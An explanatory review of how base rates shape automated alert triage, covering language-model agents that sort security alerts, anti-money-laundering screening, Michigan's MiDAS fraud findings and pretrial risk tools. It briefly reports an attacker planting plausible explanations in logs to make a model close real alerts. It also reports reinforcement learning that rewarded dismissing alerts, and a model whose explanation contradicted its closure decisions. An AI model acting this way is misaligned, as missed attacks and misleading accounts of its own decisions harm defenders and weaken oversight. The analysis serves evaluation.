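In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found that when language models sorted security alerts, missed attacks were more often a problem than false alarms. They built a test called ALERT-BENCH by replaying four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through ordinary monitoring software. Their sample contained 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 (18%) came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless.

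Two kinds of automated scan produced 220 of the attack alerts. One requested many web addresses to find which existed, and the other checked for weaknesses in the publishing software WordPress. These alerts resemble the failed attempts in Yang and colleagues' data more than the true attacks, so a share of 18% is plausible for a team that wants to catch scans.

The tests used an agent, meaning a model that can act through tools, in this case by searching the logs. It received one alert at a time, looked for related activity, and either closed the alert or escalated it to an analyst. Tsegai and colleagues organised the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025, in five ways. The counts below follow from their published rates:

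| Method | How the agent works | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next step | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-consistency | Investigates three times and takes the majority decision | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-refine | Criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
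| Chain of verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest method escalated only one harmless alert in more than a thousand, but it closed two in five attack alerts. More elaborate reasoning did not help. Chain of verification processed more than six times as much text as the direct prompt and missed the most attacks.

Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. When none of ReAct's searches returned a record, it closed 98.6% of the attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search succeeded. An empty result may mean that nothing else happened, or that the agent searched for the wrong name or hour.

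Across the five methods, agents closed 1,148 alerts after investigations that found nothing. Of those alerts, 211 (18.4%) came from the attack, almost exactly the share in the whole sample, so closing them was no safer than closing alerts at random. An empty search had a likelihood ratio of about 1, like the change of phone that is equally common among suspects and harmless people, but the agents often treated it as a reason to close the alert. The empty results may not have caused every closure, since alerts that returned nothing may also have been harder to judge.

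The agent made more errors after reviewing its own work with either of two methods, self-refine and chain of verification. Self-refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. Chain of verification corrected 25 and introduced 132. Self-refine raised the number of false alarms from 8 to 65, while chain of verification cut the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of the 95 self-refine changes, the agent had found no new records, so it was only reinterpreting what it already had.

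A closed alert may never be reviewed again, which is a reason to search more before closing an alert than before escalating one. Four of the five methods searched less before closing. ReAct, for instance, averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

The five methods also missed different attacks. Between them, they escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, so the evidence needed to recognize an attack was usually available. A team could escalate every alert that any method flagged, but it would also have to examine 143 harmless ones.

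### A stricter procedure for closing alerts

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to address these failures. One agent, the Strategist, gathers evidence and proposes a decision. A second, the Adversary, receives the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A third, the Judge, makes the final decision or asks for more evidence. The Judge may close an alert only if there is evidence of an innocent explanation or the search was complete enough, and may escalate one only if there is concrete evidence of an attack.

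With the same model and alerts, AIDA missed 7 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 12 harmless ones. Its precision was 94.8%, but 18% of the alerts came from an attack. Suppose only 1 alert in 1,000 came from an attack and AIDA's error rates stayed the same. Out of 100,000 alerts, it would catch 97 of the 100 attack alerts and escalate 1,173 harmless ones, for a precision of about 7.6%. At 1 in 10,000, its precision would be 0.8%.

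A lookup table would have done slightly better than AIDA on this test. Each alert includes the rule that raised it, and two rules, both triggered when a web server rejects a request, raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A table that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed 5 attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would have been 0.989, compared with 0.958 for AIDA.

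Writing this lookup required knowing which alerts were real. It would also fail on an ordinary network, where rejected requests can also come from broken links and badly written programs. But ALERT-BENCH contains no harmless alerts from those two rules, so it does not test whether AIDA can tell a scan from a broken link. On a network with many broken links, AIDA's false-positive rate might be much higher than the 1.2% measured here.

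The shortcut makes the five simpler methods look worse, since they missed attacks that came from only two rules. It also makes AIDA's success less informative, because an instruction to take scans seriously could be enough to get most answers right. AIDA's prompts include such an instruction, with a warning that when someone is scanning a network, the alert may be the only evidence, and that finding no related events does not make the alert harmless. Tsegai and colleagues had also adjusted the prompts using 170 other alerts from the same recording.

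A smaller test suggests that the instructions accounted for much of the system's accuracy. On 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from the attack, the Strategist alone caught 50 attack alerts and raised 5 false alarms. The full system also caught 50 and raised 1 false alarm, but it processed about five and a half times as much text.

In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist wanted to escalate. Because it never escalated an attack alert that the Strategist wanted to close, the gain in recall must have come from the Strategist's search and prompt, not from the debate. The debate reduced false alarms from 43 to 12, which matters more as threats get rarer. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, this would raise precision from about 2% to 7.6%.

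AIDA's high recall also depends almost entirely on the web scans. It caught 217 of those 220 alerts but only 1 of the other 5, missing all three from a scan of network services and one of the two in which the attacker gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but an attacker with administrator rights is far more dangerous than one who is still scanning.

On a second recording, where 20 of 337 alerts came from an attack that included data theft, AIDA caught 19 and escalated 2 harmless alerts. Results varied widely when other models were used in the same procedure. On the 300-alert sample, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1. Gemma4 31B caught every attack, but more than a third of its escalations were false. GPT-OSS 120B missed 39% of the attacks. A team that changes its model therefore needs to retest the whole system.

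### Recall within an alert budget

A team with time to examine ten false alarms a day needs to know how many attacks it will find in that time. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) ranked alerts from most to least suspicious, worked down the list until false alarms exceeded ten a day, and reported the share of attacks found by that point, which is recall within an alert budget.

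An analyst needs about an hour to review one detection, according to *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the security company CrowdStrike. Ten false alarms would therefore take one analyst more than a working day.

Canale tested detection systems on a simulated technology company, modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The company has 200 employees and 35 sources of logs, which produce about 415,000 events a day. The simulation adds 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them. These results come from the stages before any language model is involved:

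| Detection method | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks found within the budget of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed signatures of known attacks | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Combined signals, discounted by frequency | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| The same, with rules tuned to the company | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| Tuned rules, with risk shared between linked accounts and devices | 71% | 19 | 71% |

Judged by total recall, the fixed signatures were the best of these methods, but they found nothing within the budget. The others combine weak signals about the same person, device or account, and give less weight to rules that fire often. A signal of strength s from a rule that fires f times a day gets a weight of

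w = s / (1 + f/10)

A signal of strength 0.9 gets a weight of 0.82 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.08 if it fires 100 times a day. This roughly accounts for the base rate, because if attacks are rare, most alarms from a rule that fires constantly must be false. The system then uses the weight w to update the risk r for that person or device to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). For example, two signals with a weight of 0.5 each raise the risk from 0 to 0.75.

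A security team can also miss more attacks when its organisation grows but the team does not. Canale multiplied the number of people and the amount of traffic by ten, and one of the better methods went from finding 62% of attacks to finding 32% within the same budget. The method still worked, but the same number of analysts had to pick out attacks from ten times as much harmless activity.

Some researchers set the budget as a share of harmless traffic instead of a number of alarms. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) let a fast first-stage model escalate up to 5% of harmless web requests to a slower second stage. That limit suits an automated second stage, but it would allow 50,000 escalations per million harmless requests, far too many for people to read. The researchers also found that detectors trained on known attacks can classify an unfamiliar kind of attack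 as harmless with high confidence, so staying within a budget does not guarantee that new attacks reach the second stage.

### What the model removes from the queue

Canale next had language models sort the alerts from the detection stage. The scored period lasted a day and a half and contained 73 attacks. The detection stage had found 39 of them and raised 114 alerts, 65 of which were real. In the basic version, a model could close an alert by calling it benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7.

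| Set-up | False alarms a day | Detected attacks lost, of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 (44%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with limits on closing | 7.3 | 11 (28%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 (31%) |
| Gemini 4, able to search for more evidence | 9.3 | 9 (23%) |

In the basic version, both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also lost between 31% and 44% of the attacks that the detection stage had found. An attack counts as lost only if the model closed every alert about it. Gemini 4 closed 21 of the 59 alerts in which it could see part of an attack, but some of those attacks were not lost because other alerts about them stayed open.

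Removing 90% of false alarms would not solve Axelsson's problem either. Gemini 4's check raised precision from 57% to 88%, which multiplied the odds that a remaining alert was real by a little under six. If only 1 alert in 1,000 had been real initially, the same check would have raised precision to about 0.6%.

Canale then used fixed rules to limit which alerts the model could close. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more go straight to an analyst. Gemini 4 processes the rest, and may close an alert only if it classifies the alert as benign with at least 0.9 confidence.

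In three simulated two-day periods, the detection stage found 127 of 209 attacks. Of those, 102 would reach an analyst whatever Gemini 4 answered, and the other 25 depended on its answer. Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. On three new periods, generated after the design was final, it lost 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it. The first result was partly luck, since a model with a true loss rate of 10% would lose none of 25 attacks about 7% of the time.

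The fixed rules account for only part of the performance. When Canale replayed the alerts without the limits on closing, recall fell from 60.7% to 58.7%, a difference of four attacks. The quality of the detection stage mattered much more. In one period, Gemini 4 preserved 37% of all attacks when its alerts came from the simpler method of combining signals, and 67% when they came from the method that shares risk between linked accounts and devices. False alarms were 3.3 a day in both cases.

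The second method helps keep attacks from being missed because it usually raises several alerts about each one. In the first three periods, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but every attack it could have missed had another alert that stayed open. The extra alerts make more work for analysts, who had to open 4.3 case files for each detected attack, compared with 2.2 under the simpler method.

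An attacker can mislead the model into closing a real alert by planting plausible explanations in the logs it reads.

### A reward for closing alerts

Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to do the sorting. It first learned from labelled examples and then from reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Apart from points for citing the right evidence, the scores for closing an alert or sending it for review were:

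| Decision | Alert is harmless | Alert is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Close | +1 | −1 |
| Send for review | 0 | +0.5 |

If the chance of an attack is p, the average reward is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p for closing the alert and 0.5p for sending it for review. The reward for closing is higher when 1 − 2p is greater than 0.5p, that is, when p is below 0.4. A model that learned this incentive perfectly would close an alert that had a 39% chance of being an attack.

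The incentive would be even more harmful in a live queue. If 1 alert in 1,000 is real, evidence that multiplies the odds of an attack by 99 raises its probability to only 9%, so the best strategy under this reward would be to close almost every alert.

Canale tested the trained model on 83 attack alerts of types missing from its training. Before reinforcement learning, it wrongly closed 36% of them. After reinforcement learning, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% across six training runs. A second pass through the labelled examples, with no reinforcement learning, reduced the figure to 13%.

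A team that tested only on familiar types of attack could have missed this problem. In a separate experiment where the training data covered every attack type, reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 26.9% to 15.6%, so such a team would have concluded that the training worked.

Canale presents the reward as only a possible explanation. Multiplying the penalty for closing an attack by five gave mixed results, and only a small part of the training data still produced any learning signal. The model's stated confidence could not show whether the explanation was correct either, because every fine-tuned version gave 0.9 for every answer.

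That constant came from the labelled examples, which all used 0.9. It also made one of the fixed rules useless, since a threshold of 0.9 lets through every closure by a model that always outputs a confidence of 0.9. When Canale replaced Gemini 4 with these small models in the complete system, one version missed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on it. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the model's answer probabilities instead, but did not test this.

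These results come from a simulation with unusually complete logs and far more attacks than a real company would face, about 49 a day among 200 people in the two-day periods. Even there, the complete system detected only 17% of attacks of types its rules had not been tuned on, compared with 88% of attacks of the types they had.

Results on real logs were much weaker. Canale ran the detection methods on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included 169 labelled cases of activity by testers playing the role of attackers. Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, the methods produced only one correct alert, which covered 19 of the cases. The records came from a single system, so there was little for the methods to link. On another set of recordings, from a US defence research programme, one method detected all three labelled attacks but raised 109 false alarms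 a day, and no method detected any when limited to ten. A language model that sorts alerts cannot recover attacks that never produce one.

### Why was dismissal so often the costly error?

The models in these experiments more often did damage by closing alerts about real attacks than by raising too many alarms, which Axelsson's argument suggests would be their main fault. The mix of alerts in the tests explains part of this. In Canale's first triage test, 57% of alerts were real, so there were fewer false alarms to pass on and many attacks to miss. If only 1 alert in 1,000 were real, the same error rates would produce a long queue of false alarms and only an occasional missed attack.

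Results also depend on how readily a model flags an alert, and some models dismissed a large share of real attacks. Khanna and colleagues tested general-purpose models on 1,000 real detections that human analysts had labelled, about 61% of them malicious. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly cleared 97.2% of the harmless detections but flagged only 47.0% of the malicious ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 31.4% of the malicious ones. Both models would have scored better on this sample with a lower threshold for flagging detections. However, CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the paper showing that its own specially trained model does better.

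Other systems catch most attacks but also flag many harmless cases. In *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), an agent from Amazon Web Services investigated 794 simulated cloud incidents, 60% of which were attacks. It caught 97.1% of the attacks but escalated 85 of the 319 harmless cases. The company estimates that experienced analysts catch 85% to 90% of real threats and clear 70% to 80% of false ones, but this estimate isn't based on the same cases. Kisielewicz and colleagues cite an experiment on web requests in which language models working alone caught at least 95.4% of attacks but flagged 49.6% to 85.0% of harmless requests.

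The systems are easier to compare if all of them face the same base rate. The last column assumes that 1 alert in 1,000 is real and that each system's error rates stay the same:

| System | Real alerts in the test | Recall | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with a direct prompt | 18% | 60% | 99% | 38% |
| AIDA | 18% | 97% | 95% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 47% | 96% | 2% |
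| Amazon's agent | 60% | 97% | 84% | 0.4% |

The tests used different alerts, so the rows can't be used to rank the systems. They do show that a system with precision above 80% in a test can have almost any precision in a live queue. They also change the comparison between the direct prompt and AIDA, which were tested on the same alerts. If 1 in 1,000 alerts were a real attack, AIDA would raise about 29 more false alarms than the direct prompt for each additional attack it caught. The direct prompt's estimated precision of 38% is very uncertain, though, because it depends on a single false alarm in the test.

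Small tests can miss a serious false-positive problem. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 alerts, half of them real, and on another 35, of which 5 were real. They report strong overall results on both sets. But even a model that cleared all 30 harmless alerts in the second set could have an actual false-positive rate of nearly 10%. At that rate, if 1 alert in 1,000 is real, only about 1 escalation in 100 would be justified.

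Wei and colleagues used several thousand investigations from working security teams, which should be more realistic. They report that the false-positive rate fell from 29.8% for a model that read only the alert to 24.9% for one that could also search, and to 14.2% for several agents with separate roles. Their description of the calculation is ambiguous. If the rate is the share of harmless alerts escalated, even the best system would have a precision below 1% when 1 alert in 1,000 is real.

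The models may have dismissed these alerts because they learned from their training text that most security alerts are false. That prior would be sensible for many live queues but not for a test in which 61% of cases are malicious. The models may instead have failed to recognise the evidence of an attack, as they seem to have done when a search returned no results. The published results cannot separate these explanations because no experiment showed a model the same alerts with different stated base rates. If stating a rate of 60% removed most of the dismissals, the prior would be the cause.

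How well a language model sorts alerts matters most when it closes them without human review. Khanna and colleagues trained one model to reason about each detection and a second to estimate whether the first was right. They set the threshold for automatic closure so that 98% of closed detections would be harmless, the level their analysts were comfortable with. In the next week's data, only 90.8% of closed detections were harmless.

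If that whole week had the same mix of cases as the 1,000-detection sample, the system would have closed about 1,100 malicious detections, compared with about 220 at the intended 98%. The team would find these errors only by reopening a sample of the closed cases.

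## What happens in fraud and money-laundering screening?

Most countries require banks to watch for money laundering, the rare crime of disguising criminal money as legitimate income, and to report customers who seem suspicious. Regulators can fine a bank for missing a case, but a bank that files a needless report loses little more than the time spent writing it.

### From payment to police report

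*The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) draws on 63 interviews to describe how banks monitor transactions. Software compares customers' transactions with patterns that banks associate with crime, such as a series of cash deposits just below the sum that triggers an automatic report. Some systems also look for departures from a customer's usual behaviour. A match raises an alert. An investigator then closes it, refers it to the team that checks customers' backgrounds, or files a suspicious activity report with the national financial intelligence unit, which passes some reports on to the police. Sanctions screening is a separate process in which the bank compares names with official lists of people it must not serve.

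Banks learn less afterwards about laundering than about fraud. A fraud victim usually complains, so the bank finds out which payments were fraudulent. Laundering rarely produces a complaint, and one of Redhead's interviewees said that "launderers don't leave a calling card." A bank also sees only the payments that pass through its own accounts, while a launderer can spread money across several banks.

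### Where the 90% to 95% figure comes from

Articles on money laundering often say that 90% to 95% of alerts are false. The industry calls this the "false-positive rate", but it is one minus precision.

Furst's *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a software vendor's blog, attributes the figure to the consultancy PwC. Redhead cites four consultancies for a wider range, 70% to 95%. The oldest of these sources is a PwC paper from September 2010, probably the one Furst had in mind. McKinsey's *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020) gives "more than 90 percent" for most banks. So the figure comes from firms that sell advice on the problem, not from an official count.

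It is still roughly in line with the best survey, *Getting to Effectiveness* by the Bank Policy Institute, a US banking trade group. The survey collected data from 19 banks. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, so 96% of alerts led to no report. These figures reflect investigators' decisions, and nobody knows how many of the closed alerts involved laundering or how many of the reported customers were innocent.

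| Share | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions that lead to a report | Less than 0.005% | Redhead |
| Alerts that lead to a report | 2% to 10% | Redhead's interviews |
| Alerts that lead to a report, 19 US banks | 4% | Bank Policy Institute |
| Reports that prompt a follow-up from law enforcement | 4% (median bank) | Bank Policy Institute |

If the last figure held for all 19 banks, about 1 alert in 625 would have led to a follow-up. Rates also differ widely between types of business. Redhead cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which 14% of alerts led to a report in retail banking, but only 0.2% in capital markets. Interviewees estimated that 50% to 60% of concerns raised by bank employees themselves lead to a report, because the employee has already considered the innocent explanations.

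### How many reports do the authorities use?

Europol, the EU's police agency, found that police investigated only about one in ten of the nearly one million transactions European banks flagged in 2014, according to BusinessLive's *Of all money-laundering transactions in Europe, only 10% are investigated* (2017). Former senior police officials whom Redhead interviewed for an earlier study estimated that 1% to 2% of reports were immediately useful.

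FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, is the US financial intelligence unit. Its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. It also states that 11.7% of new criminal investigations by the IRS, the tax agency, began with a report that financial institutions must file. Of those investigations, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report.

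Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, used these percentages to argue for abolishing the reporting law, estimating that the IRS opened 2,631 investigations and that reports started only about 275 of them. But the estimate of 275 covers only investigations started by suspicious activity reports, while most of the 28.7 million reports are routine notices of large cash transactions. Counting only suspicious activity reports, there was about one such IRS investigation for every 17,500 reports.

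Even that understates how much the reports are used, because other agencies read them too. In 88.6% of the IRS's new cases, the main suspect had at least one report on file. Investigators seem to use the reports mostly as an archive to search once they have a suspect. That may justify collecting them, but it is different from using them to identify suspects in the first place.

### Can language models clear the alerts?

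The most informative recent test, *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026), used 12,200 fictional bank customers, of whom 1,200 represented people on UK or EU sanctions lists. A conventional name-matching program raised the alerts, and three open models, which a bank could run on its own computers, decided which to close. Under a written policy, the models could close an alert only if the customer's date of birth clearly conflicted with the list or the name was clearly different. They had to ignore small discrepancies, such as a day and month in the wrong order.

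Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that closed an alert whenever the dates conflicted. The table leaves out 20 listed people whose dates Huyut had accidentally made too different from those on the list. The last column assumes that only 1 in 1,000 customers with an alert is on a list and that the error rates stay the same.

| Method | Listed people missed, of 1,097 | Innocent people escalated, of 1,653 | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
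|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 0 | 298 | 79% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 | 206 | 84% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24 | 86 | 93% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 7 | 99% | 19% |

About 40% of the customers with alerts were on a list, which is far higher than is realistic. The Bank Policy Institute's members reported a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or 1 in 2.5 million, when they screened payments and accounts. The 19% estimate for Gemma is also uncertain because it is based on seven errors, so chance alone could put it anywhere from about 10% to 32%.

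The models saved work by judging whether names matched. Huyut had included innocent customers who shared a listed person's date of birth and had a similar but different surname. The date rule escalated all of them, while Gemma correctly classified nearly all as different people. Such coincidences are probably rarer among a real bank's customers, so the rule would escalate fewer innocent people there and the models would save less work.

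The mistake in the data changed the study's conclusion. Huyut had decided in advance to call a model acceptably safe if its miss rate was at most 2 percentage points higher than the rule's, allowing for chance. All three models passed when the faulty cases counted as misses by the rule, but failed when those cases were excluded.

The reasons for missing people also differed by model. DeepSeek treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, despite the policy. Gemma mistook reordered or misspelled names for different ones. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen judged the details compatible but closed the alert anyway, so an analyst who read only its explanation would have found nothing wrong. A program could catch that contradiction.

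The largest number of misses came from the name-matching program, which runs before any model receives an alert. It missed 83 of the 1,200 listed people, including 31% of those whose Arabic names Huyut had spelled the Turkish way.

In money-laundering screening, a model has less to check than a name and a date of birth. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, used synthetic alerts, including 20,000 generated from a statistical model of a Danish bank's data. They describe the data as strongly imbalanced, like real alerts. One version of their system gave a language model only a summary of the alert and some transactions. Another also retrieved customer records, bank policies and similar past cases, required the model to cite them, and tested whether its decision changed when a key fact changed.

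The methods can be compared without knowing what share of alerts in the data are suspicious, because dividing one method's odds of being right by another's cancels the base rate and leaves the ratio of their likelihood ratios. The last column shows each method's precision, estimated from this ratio, in a queue where the fixed rules are right 1% of the time.

| Method | Recall | Precision in the test | Precision where the rules reach 1% |
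|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 78% | 18% | 1% |
| Language model alone | 60% | 31% | 2% |
| Conventional model of the payment network | 71% | 46% | 4% |
| Language model with records and checks | 75% | 53% | 5% |

The language model alone was worse than the conventional network model on both measures, and 38% of its citations referred to evidence that did not exist. Access to records accounted for most of the improvement, since a version without the final checks reached a precision of 49% and a recall of 73%. But even the best system would be wrong about 19 times in 20 in the queue assumed here.

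### The bank that cried wolf

Better alerts might not lead a bank to file fewer reports. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) attributes excessive reporting to the penalties. The government fines a bank if it prosecutes someone for laundering and finds that the bank had not reported the transaction. There is no fine for reporting an innocent customer, so a bank worried about fines reports too much.

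In the model, a bank that monitors a transaction receives a signal, high or low, about whether it is laundering. Let α be the base rate and δ the probability that the signal is right, which is the same for laundering and legal transactions. Bayes' rule gives the chance of laundering after each signal:

after a high signal: αδ / (1 − α − δ + 2αδ)

after a low signal: α(1 − δ) / (α + δ − 2αδ)

Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering and a bank's signal, high or low, is right 90% of the time. The chance of laundering is then 8.3% after a high signal and 0.11% after a low one. If the bank reports only high signals, the reported transactions are more than eight times as likely as average to involve laundering, so the government knows where to look. If the bank reports every transaction, only 1% of the reports involve laundering, and the government can't tell which ones are more suspicious because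 it sees the reports but not the signals.

A bank has reason to report even low-signal transactions when the expected fine for staying silent exceeds the cost of a report. That happens once the fine is larger than

cost of a report / (chance of laundering after a low signal × chance that the government uncovers it)

If a report costs $1,000 and the government would uncover one laundering case in ten, raising the fine above about $8.9 million makes the system less informative. Takáts therefore recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, which would make banks pay for some of the attention their reports take up.

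Takáts found support in US data, where fines and reports had both risen while prosecutions for laundering had fallen and estimates of the amount laundered had stayed stable. Recent European figures fit the same pattern. According to FIU-Nederland's *Annual review 2024*, Dutch institutions filed almost 3.5 million reports in 2024, up from more than 2 million the year before, but the number of transactions that the unit declared suspicious fell from 180,578 to 118,408. Boffa (2026) writes in *Reports of suspicion surge by 40% in Germany* that German reports rose by 41% in 2025 to 374,693, while the number of analyses sent to law enforcement fell sharply.

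None of these trends proves that extra reports buried the useful ones. The German unit was also becoming more selective about what it passed on. PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* describes a more worrying case, where a large scheme using fake merchants ran for years in Germany despite several hundred suspicious activity reports.

The best evidence against a simple version of the theory comes from Italy. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after official inspections, using other banks as a control. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This suggests that some pressure can produce useful information. Takáts's model allows for this, because in it a bank that faces no fine has no reason to monitor anyone.

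### What cheaper reports would change

Writing a suspicious activity report currently takes a lot of work, which gives banks a reason not to report everything, although estimates of the time vary widely. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* cites a Bank Policy Institute survey that put the average at 21.41 hours, while FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours.

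A language model that gathers the records and drafts the report would weaken this restraint. In the example above, cutting the cost of a report from $1,000 to $100 lowers the threshold from $8.9 million to about $890,000. Fines that previously encouraged careful reporting could then lead a bank to report everything.

The same technology could improve the bank's judgement. If the signal were right 99% of the time instead of 90%, the chance of laundering after a low signal would fall to about 0.01%, and the threshold would rise back to about $9.8 million. Whether automation leads banks to over-report therefore depends on whether it reduces errors as fast as it reduces costs. Drafting a report is easier for a language model than judging a transaction, and the tests by Huyut and by Torres and colleagues show no tenfold fall in both kinds of error.

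In *More SARs, not better ones*, Butler expects AI agents to increase the number of suspicious activity reports over the next two to four years. Banks have an incentive to file more of them. Jim Richards, a former head of anti-money-laundering at Wells Fargo, told Butler that nobody had ever got into trouble for filing too many. According to Redhead, FinCEN has also fined banks for capping alerts at the number their investigators could handle. A bank that sets itself an alert budget may therefore be breaking the law.

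Two changes could weaken the effect. First, banks could send a well-calibrated probability with each report. Takáts assumes that a short report cannot convey everything the bank knows, but these probabilities would let the government identify the most suspicious cases even among many reports. Second, regulators could change what they reward. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) describes an April 2026 proposal to put more weight on measurable effectiveness and useful information than on following a process. The proposal would help only if useless reports counted against a bank.

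### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In banking, an investigator usually reviews an alert before the bank acts against the customer. Michigan removed that step for many people who claimed unemployment benefits. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases. MiDAS was a conventional computer program, not a language model. The agency also ran it on older claims, some dating back to 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

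One source of error was that employers reported pay to the agency as a quarterly total, which did not show which weeks a person had worked. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in January and February, lost the job and claimed benefits in March. Spreading the total over the quarter's 13 weeks makes it look as if the person earned $500 a week even while claiming benefits, so an honest claimant appears to have hidden wages.

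The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for people who had not appealed:

| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed 85% of the findings the program made on its own and 44% of those an investigator had handled. This gap does not measure how much human review helped, because the cases that went to an investigator may have differed from the others. Overall, the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. The often-quoted error rate of 93% dates from before the agency had finished its review.

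Most of the reversals involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The program had found real discrepancies in those cases, and the mistake was to treat them as evidence of intent. Honest claimants also create discrepancies when they misunderstand forms or misreport dates. If they account for most of the people with discrepancies, a discrepancy alone will usually be the result of an honest mistake.

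Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state acknowledged its program had automatically imposed large fines and penalties on people accused of fraud, and that no person had double-checked the program's conclusions. After a review, the agency began refunding more than $20.8 million to people who had already paid.

Claimants sued in federal and state courts. In the federal case, the agency agreed to review the disputed findings and reverse those that were wrong. In the state case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which began in 2015, claimants accused the agency of seizing property without due process. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement in October 2022, and a judge gave it final approval in January 2024.

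Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that the class's members, about 3,000 people, would get back more than 100% of what the agency had wrongly taken. MIRS, in *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), reports that the agency had first estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected. The judge praised the lawyers for winning full repayment for everyone the Michigan Supreme Court's limits allowed them to represent.

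## What happens when the alarm is about a possible attacker?

Michigan could at least refund the people it wrongly accused, but a mistaken prediction of violence can put someone in jail or bring armed police to their door. A missed attacker can kill people. Courts, AI companies, schools and border police now act on automated warnings that someone may be dangerous, although few of the people they screen are.

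### Tools that predict violence before trial

US courts use risk assessment tools on more than a million defendants a year to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Many of these tools are simple points systems, not language models. They add up items on a person's record, such as past arrests, convictions and missed court dates. Pollanen examined how well they predict an arrest for a violent felony during release, which happens to between 2% and 5% of defendants in most places. At a base rate of 3%, a "high-risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve ratios between 2 and 6.

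A public dataset on COMPAS, a commercial tool, covers 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS gave a high-risk label to 39.6% of the people whom police later arrested for violence and to 9.2% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. The dataset defines violence broadly, which raises the base rate to 17.3%, but even so only 47% of the high-risk labels were right. At a base rate of 3%, the same tool would label about 101 of every 1,000 defendants high-risk, and police would later arrest only 12 of those for violence. A court that detained all 101 would hold more than eight people for each violent offence it prevented.

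The rest of the evidence is less direct. Pollanen cites a review of 19 tools with a median "area under the curve" of 0.68, and infers that their likelihood ratios are in the low single digits. That inference depends on the cut-off. A stricter one usually raises the ratio, but it would not help much here. If the scores of violent and harmless defendants follow bell curves of equal width, a tool with an area of 0.70 that flagged only 1% of harmless defendants would still have a ratio below 6 and would miss 94% of violent defendants.

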